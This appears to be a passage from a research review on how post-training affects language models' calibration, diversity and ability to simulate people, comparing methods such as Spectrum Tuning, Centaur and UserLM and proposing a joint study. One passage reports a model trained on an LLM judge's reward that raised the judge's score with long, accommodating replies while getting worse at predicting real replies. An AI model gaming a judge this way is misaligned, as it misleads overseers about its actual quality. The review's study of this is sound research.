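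3. Place a description of the source at the beginning, but leave it out 20% of the time.
4. Join everything into one sequence, with an end marker after each output.
5. Calculate the log-loss on the outputs and end markers only. If there is no description, also skip the first output, since the model has nothing to base it on.
6. Adjust the weights to lower this loss, and go through the whole dataset only once.

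Training on the first output teaches the model to spread its probability over everything that fits the description. For example, if the source is a shuffled list of Asian countries, any country might come first, so the model can't learn to favour one. Training on each later output teaches the model to update its predictions based on the earlier examples. Training for a single epoch limits memorisation, which would otherwise make the model overconfident.

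Sorensen and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 8B this way and tested them on data sources kept out of training. On the seven datasets of opinions and other response distributions, the models' JS divergence was lower than the base model's in 10 of 21 comparisons, equal in 10 and higher in 1. On GlobalOpinionQA, Gemma's divergence fell from 0.094 to 0.077. Coverage of valid answers rose from about half to over 90%. Starting from the standard tuned models instead of the base models gave the same average divergence.

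When learning from examples, the Spectrum-tuned models had lower loss than their base models in 14 of 15 multiple-choice comparisons and tied in the other. On free text, they mostly matched the base models. Given only a task description, they produced an average of 36.7 distinct valid answers in 100 attempts, compared with 5.8 for the base models and 11.7 for the standard tuned models.

Lower loss doesn't always mean better use of the examples. On the flight choices, Spectrum Tuning cut the three models' losses to between 1.08 and 1.12, about what guessing evenly among the valid answers would give. The models had mostly stopped putting probability on invalid answers, but Llama's accuracy fell from 42.0% to 33.4%, which is chance. Accuracy did improve on the number game, from 64.3% to 70.2% for Gemma and from 62.5% to 69.1% for Llama.

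The cost in general ability is large compared with standard tuning. Each cell below gives the Spectrum-tuned model's score, then the standard tuned model's.

| Test | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 5.9 / 53.8 | 30.4 / 63.1 | 3.6 / 24.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 40.7 / 80.6 | 71.2 / 87.1 | 37.7 / 79.3 |
| Knowledge and reasoning (MMLU-Pro) | 45.8 / 59.2 | 58.4 / 68.4 | 35.8 / 48.1 |

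The Spectrum-tuned models score close to their base models, so the tuning did little harm. But this doesn't show that an assistant can stay conditionable, because the tuned models never became assistants. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that being an assistant and staying conditionable may conflict so deeply that developers will need separate models. They did not test log-loss on ordinary documents or writing from a given date.

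### Centaur and models of public opinion

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) used a similar approach for psychology, fine-tuning Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, the smaller predecessor of Psych-201. They applied the loss only to the tokens that record people's responses. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) identifies the training method as QLoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed in compressed form and trains a small number of added weights.

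*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* tested Centaur on Psych-201 tasks that were not in its training data. Centaur's predictions improved by an average of $d=0.28$ (standard error 0.10), whereas ordinary instruction tuning worsened predictions by 0.11. Post-training can therefore make a model more human-like, even on new experiments.

Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the transcripts. Training on thousands of sessions teaches a model to expect one of the permitted keys as the next token, which lowers its loss even if it has learned nothing about the participant. Rescaling both models' probabilities to sum to one over the permitted keys would remove this advantage. *Taming the Centaur(s)* also warns against treating accurate predictions as evidence that Centaur thinks like a person, and calls for closer scrutiny of its training data.

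Fine-tuning on survey data gives similar results for populations. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,362 questions and about 70,000 response distributions from subgroups. This reduced the gap between the models' answers and human answers by up to 46% compared with other methods, and the improvement carried over to new surveys and groups.

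*Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) compared base and tuned models as starting points for fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the base Llama 3 matched human answers better than the tuned version, scoring 0.765 against 0.613 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. After fine-tuning, the tuned version was slightly ahead. A little more training could therefore reverse the effect of standard tuning on survey answers. The models still predicted answers less accurately for new questions than for new countries, so they had learned more about how countries differ than about how people would answer an unfamiliar question.

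### Models trained to imitate users

For free text, the base model was the better starting point when Naous and colleagues trained Llama models to write users' messages. A post-trained model may relearn how to choose among a few survey options more easily than the full range of ways people write.

The best user-trained model, UserLM-8b, had a perplexity of 14.9 on conversations from a dataset it had not trained on, and 7.4 when it also received a short summary of what the user wanted. The base model scored 40.9 with the summary, but an unfamiliar prompt layout probably inflated that figure, so the summary's effect within each model is more informative. The summary lowered log-loss by 0.70 for UserLM-8b, 0.79 for the base model and only 0.10 for the standard tuned model. User training therefore kept most of the base model's responsiveness to the summary and made its predictions much better.

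UserLM-8b's opening messages were also about as varied as real users' (94.6% against 94.0% on a measure of shared words), while GPT-4o playing the user scored 74.4%. Naous and colleagues did not test calibration or opinions, so UserLM-8b may still misjudge how often users hold a particular view.

In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) provide the clearest evidence that the training objective matters. They trained the tuned Qwen2.5 3B on the same everyday conversations in four ways. Two versions used RL, with a language model judging how closely a reply matched the meaning and information of the real one. The other two maximised the probability of the real reply. In each pair, one version could reason before replying.

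For the version that reasons, the probability of the real reply $y$ depends on the model's private reasoning $z$. Training maximises a lower bound on its log-probability given the conversation $x$:

$$\log P(y\mid x)\ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[\log P(y\mid x,z)\bigr]$$

Reasoning earns a reward only if it makes the person's actual words more probable.

| Training | Mean log-probability of the real reply | Wins against the real reply |
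|---|---|---|
| None | −3.56 | 36.5% |
| Real replies (SFT) | −1.72 | 47.25% |
| Real replies, with reasoning | −1.24 | 49.75% |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 | 0% |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning | −10.2 | 0% |

The judge's scores rose steadily during training even as the model got worse at predicting people. The model learned to write long, accommodating replies that covered every point in the real reply. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) describes a similar reward as encouraging a model to match roughly what the user said but not how they said it. Reasoning helped when the model was trained to predict the reply, but did great harm when it was trained to raise the judge's score.

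The win rates come from two annotators and 100 conversations, so the small difference between the two likelihood methods is uncertain. Gandhi and colleagues also trained with a weak KL penalty and used one dataset for both training and testing, so their results don't show whether the models could still predict other kinds of writing.

### Comparing the methods

The table lists the main result for each method on each kind of test. An empty cell means the studies discussed here report no such test. "Ordinary assistants" combines results from several groups of matched pairs.

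| Method | Compared with | Log-loss on human text | Learning from examples | Opinions of a population | Author, genre or date | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistants | Base | Worse in 30 of 30 | Accuracy lower in 35 of 76, higher in 7 | Worse in 20 of 21 | Grammar less human | Lower |
| Olmo 3 Think | Base | | | | | 38% retained |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Base | | | | | 34% retained |
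| Olmo 3 RL-Zero | Base | | | | | 93% retained |
| Soft Preference Learning | DPO | | | | | Higher for similar quality |
| Matching a mix of perspectives | Chosen target | | | | | Mix closer to target |
| MaD-RL | Chosen target | | | | | Mix closer to target |
| Spectrum Tuning | Base | | Loss lower in 14 of 15 | Better in 10, equal in 10, worse in 1 | | 36.7 valid answers, against 5.8 |
| Centaur | Base | | Better by $d=0.28$ | | | |
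| Survey fine-tuning (Suh and colleagues) | Other methods | | | Gap up to 46% smaller | | |
| UserLM-8b | Base | Perplexity 7.4, against 40.9 | | | | Close to real users |
| Likelihood of real replies | Tuned model | 1.24 to 1.72, against 3.56 | | | | |
| Judge's reward for replies | Tuned model | 4.4 to 10.2, against 3.56 | | | | |
| Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on period books | Tuned model | | | | Dating error 2.9 years, against 27.5 | |

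Spectrum Tuning has the broadest support, with results in three columns. It is the only alternative here that beats base models on both opinions and learning from examples. Training on real replies has the best-controlled evidence, because Gandhi and colleagues changed the objective but kept the same conversations. The methods designed to produce a varied assistant have results only for diversity, so we don't know whether they preserve any other part of conditionability.

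The methods that beat their base models had an advantage because their tests resembled their training. Centaur was trained and tested on experiments, and UserLM-8b on messages to chatbots. Narrow tests like these can miss losses in other abilities, as when the fine-tuned GPT-4.1's cloze score fell while its style improved.

### Prompting and selection

Some remedies leave the model's weights unchanged. Sorensen and colleagues cite several papers which found that asking a tuned model for several answers at once reduces repetition. A model writing five metaphors in one reply can see the earlier ones and avoid repeating them. This helps a writer who wants ideas, but it doesn't change the model's distribution for a single answer. The five metaphors also don't show how often people use each one, and the technique can't improve the probability the model assigns to a real letter.

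Kang and colleagues propose a tandem model, in which a base model writes several candidate replies and a tuned model picks one without rewriting it. The base model provides wording as varied as people's, and the tuned model removes candidates that are off topic. Tandem models had the best overall accuracy and diversity in the paper's experiments on simulated conversation.

The design also limits how far the tuned model can narrow the output. Picking one of $N$ independent samples can make any reply at most $N$ times as likely as under the base model. With eight candidates, a stock reply that the base model writes 1% of the time can't exceed 8%. The design doesn't similarly protect replies that the tuned model selects against, since the model can reject them whenever there is an alternative. Users who are rude or give up halfway could therefore almost disappear from the simulation, even though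 the base model predicts them well.

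## Whether the measures agree

If all these scores reflected the same property, the gaps in the comparison of tuning methods would hardly matter, because a method that did well on one test would probably do well on the others.

For ordinary assistants, the tests mostly show the same direction of change after tuning. Kang and colleagues found that tuning raised log-loss on human conversation in all 30 of their comparisons. Sorensen and colleagues found that it moved token probabilities away from real response distributions in 20 of 21 comparisons and worsened calibration in all ten comparisons for Gemma and Qwen. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, the finished Olmo 3 models' answers were closer in meaning to one another than the base model's were on all 15 tasks. Llama 3.1 8B worsened least on few-shot loss (its loss after examples in the prompt), calibration and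 response distributions.

That is weak evidence for a single property. A drug can lower blood pressure and cause drowsiness in every patient, but drowsiness is not a measure of blood pressure. If the tests measured a single property, the models that lose most on one test should also lose most on the others.

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, measured calibration and the variety of written explanations in three matched pairs of base and tuned models on three question-answering benchmarks. In all nine comparisons, tuning worsened the calibration of answer probabilities and made the explanations for an answer more alike. But the sizes of the two changes were only weakly correlated (about 0.16, calculated from the published averages). Nine comparisons from three model pairs are too few to establish how closely the two changes are linked.

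### Spectrum Tuning's ablations

An ablation changes one part of a method at a time to see what that part contributes. Sorensen and colleagues ran several ablations of Spectrum Tuning and gave every variant the same tests, so the measures can be compared across variants. The table shows averages over three model families. Loss and accuracy are for multiple-choice tasks with examples in the prompt, and are given relative to the default method. Divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence for prompts with only a description, and yield again counts distinct valid answers.

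| Variant | Few-shot loss | Few-shot accuracy | Divergence | Yield from a description | Yield from three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrum Tuning (default) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.069 | 36.7 | 42.1 |
| Base model | 1.19 | 0.99 | 0.083 | 5.8 | 37.2 |
| Standard tuned model | 2.62 | 0.98 | 0.228 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Trained on first output only | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.067 | 37.9 | 33.0 |
| Trained on last output only | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.103 | 17.1 | 35.4 |
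| Small set of capability data | 1.03 | 0.99 | 0.111 | 12.7 | 21.2 |
| Equally small set of Spectrum data | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.086 | 21.8 | 35.5 |
| Different starting values for format markers | 1.43 | 1.03 | 0.063 | 28.0 | 30.0 |

Training on only the last output teaches a model to predict after it has seen many examples, but not from the description alone. Its few-shot loss stayed within 2% of the default, but its divergence rose to 0.103, worse than the base model's, and its yield from a description fell by more than half. Training on only the first output did not worsen divergence or the yield from a description, but the yield from examples fell from 42.1 to 33.0. So training can weaken a model's ability to use a description with little effect on its ability to use examples, or the reverse, even when the models start from the same weights and train on the same data.

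Judged by few-shot loss alone, the two small datasets look equally good, since the models trained on them both have a loss of 1.03. One dataset consists of capability tasks, which draw on what a model already knows or can do, and the other of the usual Spectrum mixture. But the model trained on capability tasks had a clearly higher divergence and produced far fewer distinct answers from three examples.

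The last row has the best divergence and accuracy in the table but a poor loss. For this variant, the researchers gave the special tokens that mark the format the starting values of ordinary brackets. The measures probably disagree because the researchers rescale the probabilities of valid answers to sum to 1 before calculating divergence, while log-loss also penalises probability on invalid text. The extra loss is roughly 0.6 nats per answer, which a model would incur by putting a little under half of its probability on invalid text.

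Base and standard tuned models also swap places on yield, depending on whether the prompt contains examples.

Across all eleven configurations in the full set of ablations, few-shot loss and divergence have a correlation of 0.86, but nearly all of this apparent agreement comes from one extreme row, the standard tuned models. Without that row, the correlation is −0.31. The negative figure is weak evidence of an inverse relationship, because only ten rows remain and seven of their losses lie between 1.00 and 1.08. But the change does show that a good few-shot loss does not guarantee a good match to a population.

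### Centaur on two benchmarks

Centaur, the Llama model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, ranks differently relative to ordinary instruction tuning on two benchmarks, Psych-201 and SimBench. The Psych-201 column comes from *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, and the SimBench scores come from Hu and colleagues. The Psych-201 figure for instruction tuning is an average over several model families. Minitaur is the 8-billion-parameter version of Centaur.

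| Model | Psych-201, relative to base | SimBench, 70B | SimBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base Llama 3.1 | 0 | 1.21 | 4.12 |
| Centaur or Minitaur | Better by $d=0.28$ | 8.54 | 14.50 |
| Instruction-tuned | Worse by $d=0.11$ | 16.56 | −0.15 |

On SimBench, the instruction-tuned model ranks above Centaur at 70 billion parameters, and both rank above the base model. At 8 billion, the SimBench order matches the Psych-201 order. The explanation for the reversal at 70 billion must therefore depend on model size, because a general difference between the benchmarks would appear at both sizes.

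Hu and colleagues think instruction tuning improves simulation on questions where people agree, while Centaur's tuning improves it by keeping the base model's ability to represent disagreement. That may well be true, but they also used different readouts, taking token probabilities from Centaur and written percentages from the instruction-tuned model. Small models often can't write good percentages as large ones can, which would produce this dependence on size. If Hu and colleagues had used token probabilities for all three 70B models, the ranking would probably have matched Psych-201's, since instruction-tuned models score much worse on that readout.

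The tasks also differ in that Psych-201 gives the model one person's responses so far, while SimBench gives it no history. Centaur learned from long transcripts, so SimBench tests it on a kind of prompt that its training did not cover.

Differences in numerical precision are a smaller complication. Hu and colleagues ran the 70B base model and Centaur with weights compressed to 4 bits, but used an outside service for the instruction-tuned model. In a check on the tuned 8B Llama, 4-bit compression raised the average distance from human answers from 0.262 to 0.272, equivalent to about three points on SimBench. Compression could explain some, but not all, of the eight-point gap between Centaur and the instruction-tuned model.

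### Sorting the disagreements

Most conflicts between tests come from five design choices. Each choice is between two options, and each option detects something the other tends to miss.

| Choice | With the first option, a test detects | With the second option, a test detects |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood or generation | Probability given to real text that the model would rarely write | Errors that build up once the model reads its own output |
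| Token probabilities or written percentages | How the model itself would answer | What the model can report about other people's answers |
| Examples or descriptions | Learning about an unfamiliar source | Recognising a source from its label |
| Loss or accuracy | Overconfidence and probability wasted on invalid text | Whether the right answer ranks first |
| Lexical or semantic variety | Changes of wording | Changes of content |

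Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, found the sharpest conflict between likelihood and generation. In one of their tasks, a player repeatedly chooses between two options. One is rewarded 80% of the time and the other 20%, and after 50 trials the odds swap without warning. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices better than the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 70B did. When the models played the game themselves, Llama switched options after the swap much as the learner had, while Centaur adapted weakly and in some runs kept choosing the option that was now rewarded less often.

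A model that ignores rewards shows how this can happen. Suppose a player repeats the previous choice on 90% of trials, and the model always gives a repeat a probability of 90%. Its average log-loss is 0.33, less than half the 0.69 of a coin flip. If it generated its own choices, it would drift between the two options at random and would not respond to the swap. The prediction test corrects this drift by giving the model the player's real choices as it goes, which the generation test does not do.

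In another task, people explore more when they have six choices left than when they have only one. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialised model, but didn't reproduce this effect when it made its own choices. Binz and colleagues reported in 2024 that Centaur, fed its own responses, behaved like the human population as a whole and not just like its average member. Both findings can hold if Centaur generates realistic behaviour in some tasks but not others, but a low log-loss can't be treated as proof of realistic behaviour. The measures can also disagree in the other direction. In *Chronologic*, tuning Talkie greatly improved its writing but not its likelihood score.

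The choice between token probabilities and written percentages affects calibration as well as opinion. Proskurina and colleagues also asked each model to state how likely its answer was to be right. Tuning improved the calibration of these stated probabilities in six of nine comparisons, but worsened that of the answer probabilities in all nine. On a school science test, the base and tuned Llama models both answered 82% of the questions correctly, but tuning raised average stated confidence from 49% to 90%. This made it much better calibrated, because the base model's stated confidence had been far too low.

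Games also provide evidence that examples and descriptions test different things. Shapira and colleagues used token probabilities throughout, so the readout can't explain the reversal they found. In the first round of a bargaining game, when the model has only the rules and the opening offer, tuned models predicted people better in 61 pairs and base models in 32. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4. No wording of the prompt closed the gap. When the researchers explicitly asked the models to predict what a human would do, base models still won 105 of 108 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation.

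Loss and accuracy disagree mainly about confidence, as the World Values Survey results showed for Gemma. Measures that compare distributions can also disagree. Hu and colleagues compared three of them on a group of leading models. Total variation distance and Jensen–Shannon divergence had a correlation of 0.92, so the choice between them hardly matters. Total variation distance had a correlation of only −0.57 with a score for ranking the answers by popularity. The correlation is negative because better models have lower distances and higher ranking scores. A model can be close to the public's percentages and still be wrong about which of two answers is more popular, especially when the public is nearly evenly divided.

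Measures of variety disagree even when they all count words. In Proskurina and colleagues' data, tuned models' explanations always overlapped more with each other than the untuned versions' did, but the share of distinct word pairs fell in only six of nine comparisons. The measures still disagreed when both versions chose the same answer and the researchers matched the lengths of their explanations. Fortier and colleagues, who compared prompts given to the same model, found that a count of distinct words agreed fairly well with similarity of meaning, with median correlations of 0.71 to 0.78. A word-based measure can therefore identify fairly well which prompts produce varied answers but still be a bad guide to whether tuning reduced the variety, as it was for Olmo 3.

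Changing only the answer format can reorder models. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and scored how unusual each model's answers were. He then repeated the questions without asking for one word. The most popular answers stayed almost the same; "oak" made up 94% of tree answers in one format and 95% in the other. But the two rankings of models correlated at only 0.58. In a pilot with longer answers, Ernie 4.5 ranked as the most original model on an embedding measure because of its wordiness and formatting. With one-word answers, it was more conventional than most models.

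The measures conflict on the effect of model size, and several of these causes may contribute. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger tuned Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models write less varied stories. On SimBench, which tests how well models estimate public opinion, larger tuned Qwen2.5 models do better, rising from −12 at 3 billion parameters to 28 at 72 billion. Ranking these models by conditionability would therefore give nearly opposite orders on the two tests.

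### What a joint study would need

No published study seems to have run the main tests of conditionability on a large set of matched pairs and correlated the results. Sorensen and colleagues used many tests but only three model families, while Shapira and colleagues tested 120 pairs, but only on predicting choices. Their appendix gives each pair's scores on six datasets, so readers could check whether the pairs that lose most in bargaining also lose most in price negotiation. Both tasks use the same readout, however, so a high correlation between them would be weak evidence that the results also agree with those from letters or surveys.

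*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes psychologists' standard approach to this problem. Tests of the same property should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). A multitrait–multimethod design checks both by measuring every property with every method.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, adapted this approach to 56 benchmarks and 53 models. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed more closely than benchmarks meant to measure the same thing. One test of social bias agreed more with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. All 53 models were instruction-tuned, so the study can't show what tuning changes, but its method would transfer well.

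The joint study should use matched pairs of base and tuned models and treat the change within each pair as the result. Shapira and colleagues' 120 pairs would be a good start, but they come from 23 families, and models in a family resemble each other. If 120 independent pairs gave a correlation of 0.5, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.35 to 0.62. With 23 independent families, it would run from about 0.11 to 0.76. Adding new families would therefore help more than adding other sizes of Qwen.

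Released models differ in how heavily their developers tuned them, and heavy tuning could damage several separate abilities at once, making them look like one. The study should therefore also train variants from a single base, as Sorensen and colleagues did, with changes meant to damage one ability and spare another. If scores for learning from examples and matching a population rise and fall together across released models but not across these variants, the two are different abilities that ordinary tuning happens to harm together.

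Each test would compare a correct condition with a swapped one:

| Ability | Correct condition | Swapped condition | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | The author's earlier writing | Another author's writing on the same subject | A new text |
| Date | The true year | A year decades away | A passage from the period |
| Individual | The person's earlier choices | Another participant's choices | The next choice |
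| Population | A description of the group | A description of a different group | Survey frequencies |
| Variety | A request that people answer in many ways | A request that people answer alike | Repeated human answers |

For the first four, let $L$ be the log-loss on the target. The gain from the correct condition, and the effect of tuning on that gain, are

$$g=L(\text{swapped})-L(\text{correct}),\qquad \Delta=g_{\text{tuned}}-g_{\text{base}}.$$

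A negative $\Delta$ means the tuned model benefits less from the correct condition. The researchers should also report $L(\text{correct})$ itself, as a measure of fidelity. To measure variety, they could compare the difference in answer entropy between the two requests with the same difference in people's answers.

Researchers should measure each ability in at least two ways. The prompt can present an author, date, individual or group through a description or through examples, and the model can either score real text or write its own. For populations, researchers should collect token probabilities, sampled answers and percentages the models write out, from both base and tuned models, to avoid repeating the Centaur problem.

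Prompt controls should follow Shapira and colleagues, who tried both prompt formats on both members of each pair of models. They also excluded pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on permitted answers. Excluding those pairs could hide a real failure, so it would be better to report the percentage on permitted answers separately and rescale the probabilities of those answers. Each model should have its own temperature, fitted on separate data. Researchers should score variety only among valid answers of similar length. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) cites evidence that a model can lose overall variety without losing variety among its good answers.

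The analysis could start from a simple model of pair $p$ on test $t$:

$$\Delta_{pt}=a_t\,c_p+m_{p,f(t)}+e_{pt}$$

Here $c_p$ is the change in a general conditionability that all the tests share, and $a_t$ is how strongly test $t$ depends on it. The term $m_{p,f(t)}$ is the effect of the test's format $f(t)$ on pair $p$, and $e_{pt}$ is everything else, including noise. Without the format term, tests that agree only because they are all multiple-choice could appear to measure a shared ability.

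Noise also limits how well two tests can agree. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are their reliabilities, meaning how closely each test agrees with a repeat of itself on new items, then

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{R_1R_2}.$$

Two tests of exactly the same property, with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.6, would show a correlation of only 0.55. Researchers should therefore measure each test's reliability, by splitting its items in half and comparing the scores, before interpreting a low correlation as evidence that the tests measure different abilities.

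A single score would be justified if $c_p$, estimated from some of the tests, predicted results on a held-out test in held-out model families about as well as a statistical model with several abilities. The prediction would have to work across formats, for example from author samples scored by log-loss to survey answers the model writes. It would have to hold among the deliberately trained variants. It would also have to hold without the most heavily tuned models, which the correlation in the ablations did not. Because SimBench scores closely follow general knowledge, it should also be more accurate than a prediction from the model's size and its change on a general knowledge test.

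If the tests instead fell into two groups, one for descriptions and one for examples, developers should report a score for each. The ablations suggest this split is the most likely. If the tests grouped by readout, a single score would mostly reflect how the researchers asked the question.
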